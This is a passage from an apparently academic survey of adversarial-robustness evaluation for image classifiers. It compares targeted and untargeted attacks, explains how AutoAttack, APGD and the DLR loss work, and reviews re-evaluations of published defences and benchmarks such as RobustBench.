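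A network based on the same method also won the defence track of a 2018 competition in which attackers had no access to the models. At ε = 32, twice the usual perturbation budget, it classified 50.6% of images correctly against 48 unknown attackers, compared with 40.8% for the runner-up. An image counted only if the model classified every attacker's version of it correctly. The result is evidence of resistance to attacks built on other models, which is a much weaker property than white-box robustness.

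### The same models under untargeted attack

Two groups from DeepMind later attacked the ResNet-152 models from Xie and colleagues without a fixed target, still at ε = 16/255. Qin and colleagues maximised the margin between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, using the first 1,000 test images. The table sets their results beside the scores for random targets:

| Model | Random target, 2,000 steps | Untargeted |
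|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 39.2% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | 42.6% | 7.5% |

The two models' accuracy is 33 and 35 points lower under the untargeted attack. Not all of the drop is due to the attacker's goal, because the loss function and the sample of images also changed. But extra steps towards random targets had almost stopped lowering accuracy, and an unusually hard sample can't explain the drop, because clean accuracies on the 1,000 images (64.1% and 66.8%) are slightly higher than on the full set. The attacker's goal is therefore the main cause here, whereas the number of steps accounted for nearly all the accuracy lost with ALP.

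Qin and colleagues also found that attacks reached their random target 40.0% of the time on the plain model and 38.0% on the denoising model. By the counting argument for random draws, the average image could therefore be pushed into about 400 of the 999 wrong classes on the plain model and about 380 on the denoising model. These are slight underestimates if the attack missed some reachable targets. Although most images could be pushed into hundreds of wrong classes, the random target was not one of them more than half the time.

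Gowal and colleagues tested their MultiTargeted attack on ImageNet using the same two models and a third they had trained themselves, which traded lower clean accuracy (51.4%) for more robustness. All three had been trained against random targets. The attack ran 20 restarts of 200 steps for each target class, starting with the wrong classes that had the highest logits. Untargeted PGD was given the same number of gradient computations.

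The multi-targeted attack lowered accuracy further than PGD on all three models when it used two or more target classes, but it had no advantage with only one. Two target classes already require 8,000 gradient computations per image. Qin and colleagues left multi-targeted attacks out of their ImageNet tests because looping over all 1,000 labels could take several days even on 50 graphics processors.

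The stronger MultiTargeted attack also removed the advantage that the denoising model from Xie and colleagues had over their plain model under ordinary PGD. Gowal and colleagues describe the two models as "on par" under MultiTargeted. The untargeted scores from Qin and colleagues, 7.5% and 6.3%, are consistent with this, since they differ by only 12 images out of 1,000.

Gowal and colleagues note that their finding need not contradict the original one, because the two tests had different goals. They suggest that denoising leaves fewer wrong classes within the attacker's reach. This would make random-target attacks succeed less often, but it would not help against an untargeted attack unless some images were left with no reachable wrong class. The target rates of 40% and 38% fit this explanation, but a two-point difference on 1,000 images is too small to confirm it.

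### The move to untargeted tests at 4/255

In 2019, Qin and colleagues reported their main ImageNet results for an untargeted attack with a budget of 4/255. Rice and colleagues used the same budget a year later. When Qin and colleagues attacked images at 16/255, they could see parts of objects from other classes laid over the originals. They suspected this budget was too large, since adversarial perturbations are supposed to be imperceptible, and called for more debate about what robustness on ImageNet should mean.

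Their own defence also did badly at 16/255. It penalises the model when the loss around an image departs from a linear approximation, which discourages the jagged loss surfaces that can make adversarial examples hard to find. Its accuracy under the untargeted attack was 6.1%, no better than that of the two older models, and its clean accuracy fell to 51.2%.

At 4/255, the same three training methods gave much more informative results. Qin and colleagues trained new ResNet-152 models for this budget, including their own versions of adversarial training and Feature Denoising:

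| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success rate, random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Feature Denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Local linearity penalty | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

The untargeted attack separates the third method from the other two by at least seven points, but the random-target attack does not separate them because it reached its target on only four or five of 1,000 images for each model. The last column alone would suggest that all three methods resist more than 99% of attacks. Denoising also has no advantage here, scoring 0.8 points below plain adversarial training, a difference well within the sampling error.

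The attack goal and the perturbation budget had to change together. At 16/255, untargeted attacks left every model below 8% accuracy, so there was little robustness to compare. At 4/255, random-target attacks succeeded so rarely that the models looked almost identical. The old combination of random targets at 16/255 and the new one of untargeted attacks at 4/255 both give mid-range scores, which make differences between models easier to see.

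This also makes scores from the two periods look comparable when they aren't. A plain ResNet-152 had 39.2% accuracy against a random-target attack at 16/255 in the test by Xie and colleagues, and another had 39.7% against an untargeted attack at 4/255 in the test by Qin and colleagues. Under an untargeted attack at 16/255, the first model's accuracy fell to 6.3%.

For a single model and a perfect attack, accuracy under a targeted attack at 16/255 or an untargeted attack at a smaller budget is at least as high as accuracy under an untargeted attack at 16/255. Which change raises accuracy more depends on how many classes the attacker can reach from each image and how quickly that number falls as the budget shrinks. In practice, the models also differ, because developers train them for the budget they expect to face.

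Reliably comparing an old model with a new one requires running the new test on both. Qin et al. and Gowal et al. could re-test Feature Denoising because its developers had published their trained models. Engstrom et al. could not re-test the models behind the 27.9% claimed for ALP because those models were unreleased.

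## Re-evaluations of published models across datasets

By 2020, enough groups had released their trained models for outsiders to test them all with the same attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Most were public, and Croce and Hein got the rest from the models' developers or retrained them with the developers' code. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 models. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

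AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so nobody can tune it badly by accident. It combines four attacks that tend to fail on different models.

### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Ordinary PGD needs a step size, and the best one varies from model to model. Auto-PGD (APGD) changes it during the run, and the user sets only the number of steps. A 100-step run works as follows:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε. Under ℓ∞, such a step can carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.
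2. After each gradient step, add some momentum. The new point combines 75% of the proposed move with 25% of the previous one.
3. Stop to check progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
4. At each check, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Halve it also if the last check left the step size alone and the best loss has not improved since.
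5. After halving, go back to the point with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

With ε = 8, the step size starts at 16 brightness levels. If APGD halves it at each of the first four checks, the step size falls to one level after step 70. The attack therefore explores the whole budget early and makes small improvements near the best point later. The timing of the checks depends on the planned length of the run, so a longer run also explores for longer.

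Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The six versions used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss. Where APGD clearly lost, the best fixed step size was usually 2ε, which is so large that the attack is close to a random search. Croce and Hein suspect that gradient masking made carefully chosen steps useless on those models.

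The step-size rule makes the attack modestly stronger. With cross-entropy, average accuracy over the 43 models was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version and 54.00% under APGD. Replacing cross-entropy in APGD with Croce and Hein's own loss lowered the average to 48.53%, although a few models with very large drops account for much of that decrease.

### Cross-entropy and the logit ratio

Scaling up a model's logits is enough to make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. In the panda example, where the logits are 4, 2 and 1, multiplying them all by 100 leaves the model's predictions unchanged but lowers the probability of gibbon to about 10^−87. Single-precision arithmetic can't store positive numbers smaller than about 10^−45, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD stops moving. Some training methods push the logits far apart without the developer intending it.

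Croce and Hein avoid the problem with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which is the logit-ratio loss that exposed the two bilateral models:

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, z_w is the highest wrong logit, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. The loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the image. For the panda image, it is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.67. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/300, the same value, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either.

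The denominator also affects the direction of the search. Raising only the gibbon logit by 1 increases the loss to −0.33, while raising both the gibbon and lemur logits by 1 increases it only to −0.5. DLR therefore favours perturbations that bring one wrong class's logit close to the correct one without raising the others.

For a target class t, the loss needs a different denominator:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

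Suppose the target is lemur, which has the third-highest logit. With the old denominator, the loss would be −(4 − 1)/(4 − 1), or −1, and it would stay at −1 as long as panda ranked first and lemur third, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. Averaging the third and fourth logits removes this problem, but the loss then requires at least four classes.

The margin loss, z_w − z_y, performs about as well as DLR on most models, but in its worst case it left accuracy 21 points higher than DLR did. DLR never left accuracy more than five points higher than the margin loss did.

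### The other two attacks and the nine targets

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, without a preset size limit. At each step, it approximates the boundary between two classes as a flat surface and moves towards that surface while staying as close as possible to the original image. The attack succeeds on an image if the perturbation it finds is within the perturbation budget.

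Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed on models whose gradients are useless. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and uses the model's output scores to decide which changes to keep.

| Part of AutoAttack | Goal | Uses gradients | Search per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | any wrong class | yes | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | one class per run | yes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
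| FAB | one class per run | yes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | any wrong class | no | 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits. They include every wrong class on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100, nine of 199 on Tiny-ImageNet and nine of 999 on ImageNet. Untargeted FAB considers every wrong class and needs a gradient for every class at every step, which Croce and Hein found prohibitive on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

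If an image can only be pushed into a class outside the nine targets, the cross-entropy run and Square Attack may still succeed, because they can end in any class. On the ImageNet model that Engstrom's group released, targeted APGD alone left 27.7% accuracy and all four attacks together left 27.6%, a difference of one image in 1,000. This is only weak evidence that nine targets are enough, because FAB uses the same nine and the other two attacks were much weaker on this model.

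### Targeted against untargeted runs

Croce and Hein chose targeted runs after comparing both versions of APGD with the DLR loss:

| Dataset | Models | Targeted stronger | Untargeted stronger | Largest advantage of targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 27 | 26 | 1 | 12.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.2 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.3 points |
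| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 9 | 2 | 6 (and one tie) | 0.4 points |

The targeted version was stronger in 35 of the 36 cases outside MNIST. The exception was a model whose output jumps as the input changes, so its gradients help neither version much. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the targeted version's median advantage was 2.6 points.

The comparison favours targeting somewhat, because the targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted attack had five. Gowal and colleagues removed this advantage by giving both kinds of attack 180,000 gradient computations per image. On the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, tuned PGD left 44.51% accuracy and their MultiTargeted attack left 44.05%. On the TRADES model, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. The gap is smaller than in the table, but MultiTargeted still fooled about 50 more images out of 10,000 than 180 restarts of PGD did. Gowal and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10,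 one restart per target class lowered accuracy more than hundreds of restarts of ordinary PGD.

On MNIST, by contrast, tuned PGD was a slightly stronger attack than MultiTargeted. With 1.8 million gradients per image, PGD reduced the accuracy of the model from Mądry's group to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. An attack that alternates between the two reduced it to 88.36%, which Gowal and colleagues report in their abstract as the MultiTargeted result. Their 44.03% for CIFAR-10 comes from the same mixed attack.

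The 0.22-point difference on MNIST is tiny, but it is consistent with Croce and Hein's finding that targeting was weaker on six of nine models. The differences were larger on two MNIST models that Gowal and colleagues trained. MultiTargeted left accuracy 1.0 points higher than PGD did on the larger model, but 0.6 points lower on the smaller model, which was closer to linear.

If targeted attacks are stronger because they start in more directions, an untargeted attack with a better start should be able to match them. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), added a term to the margin loss that rewards moving the model's probabilities away from those on the clean image. The term's weight shrinks to zero during the run, so it guides only the early steps. They compared five restarts of this untargeted attack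 with a multi-targeted attack on the top five wrong classes, using ten CIFAR-10 models. The guided attack was stronger on four models, the multi-targeted attack was stronger on five, and they tied on one, never differing by more than 0.21 points.

### From reported to re-tested accuracy

The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group shows what stronger attacks do to a defence that works. Croce and Hein list its reported accuracy as 47.04% and measure 44.04%. Other groups attacked it in between, with very different amounts of computation:

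| Attack | Search steps per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 20 | 47.04% |
| PGD with 10 restarts | 200 | 45.21% |
| Tuned PGD with 180 restarts | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted | 180,000 | 44.05% |
| MultiTargeted mixed with PGD | 200,000 | 44.03% |
| AutoAttack | 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | 44.04% |

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* reports the 47.04% as accuracy under 20-step FGSM. Mądry and colleagues themselves reported 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and starting from that figure would shrink the three-point drop by more than a third.

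AutoAttack matches the most compute-intensive attack in the table with about a hundredth of the steps, although a FAB step takes more computation than a PGD step. The near-identical scores may be partly luck, because the two attacks may have been run on different networks. The public challenge has two CIFAR-10 networks from the same group. Gowal and colleagues ran their most compute-intensive attacks on the one that the organisers at first kept secret, and Croce and Hein do not specify which one they used. Still, three years of stronger attacks lowered this defence's measured robust accuracy by only a few points.

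Zhang and Xu (2020) trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a method called adversarial interpolation training and reported 68.7% robust accuracy, over 20 points more than PGD-AT. AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%, which is below PGD-AT. The separate attacks already point to the problem:

| Attack | PGD-AT, Mądry's group | Zhang and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy listed as reported | 47.04% | 68.7% |
| Untargeted APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 71.40% |
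| Square Attack | 53.10% | 66.88% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 38.99% |
| Targeted APGD, DLR | 44.28% | 37.54% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 36.45% |

The scores from the three gradient-based attacks differ by at most half a point on the PGD-AT model but by 34 points on Zhang and Xu's model. AutoAttack's score is lower than that of its strongest component attack because the components break partly different sets of images. Combining them broke at least 24 more images than targeted APGD alone on the PGD-AT model and at least 109 more on Zhang and Xu's.

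Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences in nine cases. These defences add randomness to the model's computation, so the same image can get different labels. They averaged 20 gradients at each step to reduce the noise. Accuracy fell more than 10 points below the reported figure in seven cases, and one model dropped from 47.6% to 9.92%. The untargeted cross-entropy attack was the strongest of the attacks used. It keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the label has flipped, so the error is more likely to remain on the next random draw. FAB stops at the class boundary, where a slight change can undo the error.

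### Why a wide gap between attacks is a warning

All the attacks on a model search the same set of allowed perturbations. If the gradients are informative, attacks with different losses should break nearly the same images. A wide gap in the model's accuracy under different attacks therefore proves that at least one attack missed many successful perturbations. The feature of the model that weakened that attack may also be partly weakening the others, in which case even the lowest measured accuracy is too high.

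Croce and Hein's results allow a rough test of this warning. On eight of their 28 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of about 8/255, cross-entropy APGD left accuracy more than 10 points higher than targeted APGD did. For seven of these eight, accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 points below the reported figure. Of the other 20 models, three had a drop that large, and 17 lost less than six points.

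The exception among the eight is the model whose accuracy fell from 79.67% under cross-entropy APGD to 40.22% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack result was only three points below the model's reported accuracy, apparently because the original evaluation used an effective attack. Gradient masking misleads evaluators only if they rely on an attack that it affects. With the cross-entropy loss, all six versions of PGD and five restarts of APGD gave exactly 78.94% on this model. When neither the step size nor the momentum affects the result, the attack is probably not changing the input.

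The three models that lost over 10 points without a wide gap show the limits of comparing only two attacks. One of them had 2.06% accuracy under cross-entropy APGD and 0.53% under targeted APGD, against a reported 15.5%. APGD could use its gradients, and the original attack had been too weak. On another, the model with abrupt jumps in its output, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

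A gradient-free attack has less information than one with full access to the model, so when it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Square Attack beat cross-entropy APGD on the model from Zhang and Xu, and it beat both versions of APGD on the model with abrupt jumps. AutoAttack's final score for the model with abrupt jumps was 18.50%, but Croce and Hein got 8.0% on 500 images by giving Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts. AutoAttack's scores are upper estimates too, and they are likely to be least accurate on models like this one.

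By the same reasoning, the MNIST results are somewhat suspect. Square Attack was the strongest part of AutoAttack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models. It left the Mądry group's model with 88.56% accuracy, two points less than either version of APGD did. The cause may be a bumpy loss surface, as Gowal and colleagues suggest, rather than vanishing gradients. In any case, AutoAttack left 88.50% accuracy, 0.29 points more than tuned PGD had left using 1.8 million gradients.

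### Rankings that depend on the attack

If every attack overstated every model by the same amount, a weak attack would still rank the models correctly. It doesn't, because the error is largest for models with misleading gradients. Among the 28 CIFAR-10 models, the most robust under AutoAttack was one that Carmon and colleagues (2019) trained with additional unlabelled images. Under cross-entropy APGD, it came sixth:

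| Model | Cross-entropy APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Pang, Xu and colleagues (2020), ResNet-110 | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon and colleagues (2019) | 79.67% | 40.22% |
| Zhang and Xu (2020) | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang (2019), second bilateral model | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Zhang and Wang (2019) | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 61.74% | 59.53% |

All five models ranked above Carmon's are less robust under AutoAttack than the PGD-AT model from Mądry's group. Croce and Hein compared this PGD-AT model with 24 others at a budget of exactly 8/255. Eighteen beat it under cross-entropy APGD, but only nine did under the stronger AutoAttack.

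The ranking of models can change without an obvious failure of the attack. A model from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), trained with a fast one-step method, led the PGD-AT model by 1.2 points under cross-entropy APGD but trailed it by 0.8 under AutoAttack. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, the ranking stayed the same but the gap shrank. The paper's retrained PGD-AT model led the original by 5.9 points under 20-step FGSM and by 2.6 points under the paper's multi-targeted attack.

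### Rankings that depend on the dataset

Six methods in the re-evaluation have both a CIFAR-10 and an MNIST model:

| Method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | MNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.08% | 92.81% |
| PGD-AT, Mądry's group | 44.04% | 88.50% |
| Fast adversarial training, Wong and colleagues | 43.21% | 82.93% |
| Margin maximisation, Ding and colleagues | 41.44% | 91.40% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 40.22% | 90.85% |
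| Jang and colleagues | 34.95% | 87.99% |

TRADES ranks first on both datasets, but the other methods rank differently on each. Ding and colleagues (2020) train the model to increase the distance from each image to the nearest class boundary. Their method is 2.6 points behind PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points ahead on MNIST. Sampling error can't easily explain either difference.

The order of the methods on CIFAR-10 can't be inferred from their order on MNIST in the table. This doesn't prove that one method suits digits and the other photographs, because each group chose its own network and training settings for each dataset, and the settings alone can move a CIFAR-10 score by several points. Five of the six MNIST scores are between 88% and 93%, so a small change in the attack can reorder them.

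A model that Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) pre-trained on ImageNet led the PGD-AT model from Rice and colleagues by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 9.5 points on CIFAR-100. The extra images may well help more on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. However, the CIFAR-100 comparison is unfair to PGD-AT because Rice and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for that dataset, which is much smaller than the WRN-34-20 they used for CIFAR-10.

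### Four datasets with one architecture

A more recent comparison keeps the architecture fixed. In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked WRN-28-10 models for four datasets, all from one earlier paper on adversarial training with images made by diffusion models. The budget was 8/255 throughout. Each untargeted attack had a single run of 100 steps:

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
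|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 10 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Clean accuracy | 92.44% | 95.56% | 72.58% | 65.19% |
| Untargeted APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 68.27% | 44.06% | 37.43% |
| Untargeted APGD, DLR | 68.23% | 66.21% | 39.59% | 32.52% |
| Targeted APGD, DLR | 67.29% | 64.02% | 38.81% | 31.28% |
| Excess of cross-entropy over targeted | 2.99 | 4.25 | 5.25 | 6.15 |
| Excess of untargeted DLR over targeted | 0.94 | 2.19 | 0.78 | 1.24 |

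The targeted attack was the strongest on all four. It helped on SVHN, which consists of digits, like MNIST, so the poor results of targeted attacks on MNIST have more to do with the models trained on it, or with its large budget, than with the digits themselves.

The targeted scores seem close to the lowest accuracy that standard attacks can reach. For the CIFAR-10 model, RobustBench lists 67.31% under the full AutoAttack, and targeted APGD alone gave 67.29%. AutoAttack includes targeted APGD, so its figure should be no higher, and the small difference must come from random starting points. When Al-Najjar and Jelasity combined targeted APGD with any of the untargeted attacks on these four models, accuracy changed by at most 0.05 points.

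Using only cross-entropy APGD would therefore overstate the robustness of these models by three to six points, which is as large as many claimed improvements over PGD-AT. The error matters less when comparing similar models. Al-Najjar and Jelasity also attacked a larger network, WRN-70-16, on CIFAR-10. It was more robust than the smaller one by 3.2 points under cross-entropy APGD and by 3.4 under targeted APGD, so cross-entropy APGD alone would have been enough to rank the two.

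### A cheaper hybrid

Targeted runs take much longer. Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured these times in seconds on one H100 graphics processor:

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted APGD, cross-entropy | 272 | 732 | 213 | 648 |
| Untargeted APGD, DLR | 276 | 739 | 216 | 647 |
| Hybrid attack | 275 | 742 | 215 | 648 |
| Targeted APGD, DLR | 1,938 | 4,965 | 1,241 | 3,294 |

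The targeted attack took five to seven times as long as the untargeted ones, rather than nine times, probably because an attacker can skip an image once one target has broken it. This would also explain why the ratio is lowest on Tiny-ImageNet, where the attack breaks about half of the correctly classified images, and highest on CIFAR-10, where it breaks about a quarter.

The simplest hybrid changes only the gradient that APGD computes before its main loop. Al-Najjar and Jelasity compute this gradient with cross-entropy and all later ones with untargeted DLR. The excess over targeted APGD fell from 0.94 to 0.38 points on CIFAR-10 and from 1.24 to 0.16 on Tiny-ImageNet. This one gradient matters so much because APGD's first step is large enough to send every pixel to the edge of its range. DLR favours a single wrong class from the start, while cross-entropy gives some weight to all of them.

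Reversing the order, with DLR first and cross-entropy afterwards, left 69.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost two points more than the simple hybrid. Cross-entropy is useful for choosing the attack's initial direction but works less well for the later steps along it.

The best version adds a short stage between the two. For its first few steps, the attack uses targeted DLR with the sign reversed, which pushes the image away from the class that currently ranks tenth. It switches to ordinary untargeted DLR once the class in tenth place begins to settle. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found by experiment that this helps, but they did not tune the choice of tenth place. This version's excess over targeted APGD was 0.15 points on CIFAR-10, 0.13 on CIFAR-100, 0.70 on SVHN and 0.12 on Tiny-ImageNet, and it took about as long as any other untargeted run.

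These results also show that extra computation does not explain most of the targeted attack's advantage in the four-dataset comparison. The targeted attack had up to nine times as many steps as the untargeted ones, but the hybrid removes most of the gap with no extra steps. The targeted runs are still the safer choice for a final evaluation, particularly on SVHN. The hybrid would save most of the computation during development, when researchers test dozens of versions of a model.

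### Does the number of classes explain the pattern?

With cross-entropy, the excess over targeted APGD rises with the number of classes, from 2.99 and 4.25 points with ten classes to 5.25 with 100 and 6.15 with 200. A plausible explanation is that the cross-entropy gradient weights every wrong class by its probability, so with more classes the attack can be spread across more directions. DLR concentrates on the leading wrong class and should be less affected.

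The DLR results fit that account, because they show no trend with the number of classes. The largest excess, 2.19 points, is on SVHN, which has ten classes. The smallest, 0.78 points, is on CIFAR-100, but its difference from CIFAR-10 is about the size of the sampling error. The order of the two reverses on the larger WRN-70-16, where the excess is 0.88 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.22 on CIFAR-100.

Part of the trend for cross-entropy has a simpler cause. An attack can only miss images that are breakable, and the datasets differ in how many there are. On CIFAR-10, targeted APGD broke 25% of the test images, compared with 34% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The excess can be divided by these shares:

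| Share of breakable images that the attack missed | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted APGD, cross-entropy | 12% | 13% | 16% | 18% |
| Untargeted APGD, DLR | 4% | 7% | 2% | 4% |

The trend for cross-entropy still holds, but it is weaker when the excess is measured as a share of breakable images. By that measure, the excess on Tiny-ImageNet is only 1.5 times that on CIFAR-10, compared with twice when measured in percentage points.

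The number of classes thus plausibly explains some of the cross-entropy results, but it explains the DLR results poorly. Even the cross-entropy evidence comes from only four models, and the datasets also differ in image size, training images per class and how similar the classes are. The 6.15-point excess on Tiny-ImageNet may also be an underestimate. If targeted APGD used AutoAttack's usual nine targets, it tried every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but under 5% of them on Tiny-ImageNet.

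Results on ImageNet hint that targets matter more when there are many classes. Sriramanan and colleagues tested a multi-targeted version of their guided attack on one model per dataset. It was only marginally stronger than the untargeted version on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but clearly stronger on ImageNet. A cleaner test would use only CIFAR-100, training the same network on 10, 20, 50 and 100 of its classes, with the same number of images per class, and measuring both excesses each time. If the number of classes is responsible, the cross-entropy excess should grow steadily while the DLR excess stays roughly flat.

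## Benchmarks and leaderboards: what their rankings show

The re-evaluation by Croce and Hein covered models that existed in 2020. To compare newer models with those, researchers need to run the same test on all of them. The benchmark by Dong and colleagues plots many accuracy curves for each of 16 models, while RobustBench ranks every model by a single number.

### Fifteen attacks and two curves

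Dong and colleagues tested eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models, including one undefended model for each dataset. Of their 15 attacks, five had full access to the model, four used images built to fool a different model, four used only the model's output probabilities, and two used only its predicted label. Nearly all the attacks had an untargeted and a targeted version, which they scored separately. The targeted versions used one random wrong class per image as the target.

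One curve plots accuracy against the perturbation budget, ε. A search finds the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image, and accuracy at a given budget is the share of images that need a larger ε. Another curve holds ε fixed and plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. A model that loses all its accuracy after 100 steps is harder to attack than one that loses it after ten, although an attacker who can run 100 steps breaks both.

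The rows below come from their table of CIFAR-10 accuracies under untargeted attacks at ε = 8/255. BIM is PGD without the random start. NES and NATTACK use only the model's output probabilities.

| Untargeted attack | PGD-AT | TRADES | ADP | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.0% | 60.9% | 56.0% | 29.0% |
| BIM | 48.3% | 56.8% | 12.2% | 23.5% |
| BIM images built on another model | 70.2% | 72.2% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
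| NES | 65.5% | 66.7% | 12.1% | 79.7% |
| NATTACK | 48.6% | 55.8% | 2.4% | 48.6% |

TRADES beats PGD-AT under all 11 attacks in the full table, by 0.5 to 8.5 points. The smallest lead comes from images built on another model. Such comparisons aren't quite even because the two models faced different images. Dong and colleagues attacked PGD-AT with images built on TRADES, and TRADES with images built on PGD-AT. The largest lead, under BIM, is close to the nine points that Croce and Hein found with AutoAttack. The training experiments showed that much of that lead came from differences in when each group stopped training.

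For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues published only curves in an appendix, with no table of accuracies, so readers have to estimate TRADES's lead over PGD-AT under random targets from a plot.

Under untargeted attacks, PGD-AT overtakes TRADES somewhere between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.15, or about 13 to 38 brightness levels. The developers trained both models for perturbations of about eight levels. BIM succeeds on half of all images by ε = 0.030 for PGD-AT and 0.037 for TRADES, so both models have lost most of their accuracy before the order changes. The change matters to someone who expects unusually large perturbations, but TRADES still leads at the standard budget.

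The other two columns show why a benchmark needs several attacks. ADP, which combines three networks trained to make different mistakes, ties with PGD-AT under FGSM but keeps only 2.4% accuracy under NATTACK. RSE adds random noise inside the network, which spoils the gradient estimates that NES relies on. It has the highest accuracy in the table under NES but less than half of PGD-AT's accuracy under BIM.

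Averaging over the attacks would hide these failures. RSE averages 48% over the five rows but falls to 23.5% under BIM. Dong and colleagues criticise an earlier platform, DeepSec, for reporting such averages. An attacker will use whatever works best, so an image should count as broken if any of the attacks succeeds.

### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench combines attacks in this way, using AutoAttack, and publishes the resulting accuracy. A fixed set of attacks can't suit every possible defence, so *RobustBench* restricts which models may enter:

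1. The model's gradients with respect to the input must generally be non-zero.
2. The model must give the same output every time it sees the same image.
3. The model must not run an optimisation loop while classifying, as some defences do to clean up each image first.

The organisers set these rules because defences that break them often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. RSE would fail the second rule. The organisers don't apply this argument to defences with a mathematical guarantee, and *RobustBench* leaves open the possibility of loosening the rules later.

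The leaderboard has four tracks for adversarial attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models on the CIFAR-10 track for ℓ∞ attacks, 20 on the one for ℓ2 attacks, 38 on the CIFAR-100 track and 30 on the ImageNet track. Separate tracks cover ordinary image corruptions such as fog and blur. MNIST, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet have no track, so half of the six usual datasets have no shared ranking here. Targeted attacks have no track either. AutoAttack includes targeted runs but counts any wrong label as a success.

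### The leaders and PGD-AT

These were the leading entries in spring 2026, with PGD-AT models from the same tracks:

| Track | Leader | Leader's robust accuracy | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.04% (WRN-34-10), 53.42% (WRN-34-20) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WRN-70-16 | 84.97% | 69.24% (ResNet-50) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 18.95% (ResNet-18) |
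| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 59.68% | 29.22% (ResNet-50) |

The first leader comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The next two come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which also supplied the models that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked on four datasets. The ImageNet leader is a transformer trained with MIMIR. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may miss better models that nobody has submitted.

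The original PGD-AT model from Mądry's group is 79th on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10, almost 30 points behind the leader. Very little of that gap can be credited to a better training method without further checks, because the leader is a far larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images.

RobustBench has a column for extra training data, but it excludes synthetic images, presumably because they are not new photographs. The top-ranked model is therefore listed as using no extra data, although a short note beside its entry mentions the synthetic images. Readers who filter by this column alone will compare PGD-AT, trained on 50,000 images, with models trained on thousands of times as many.

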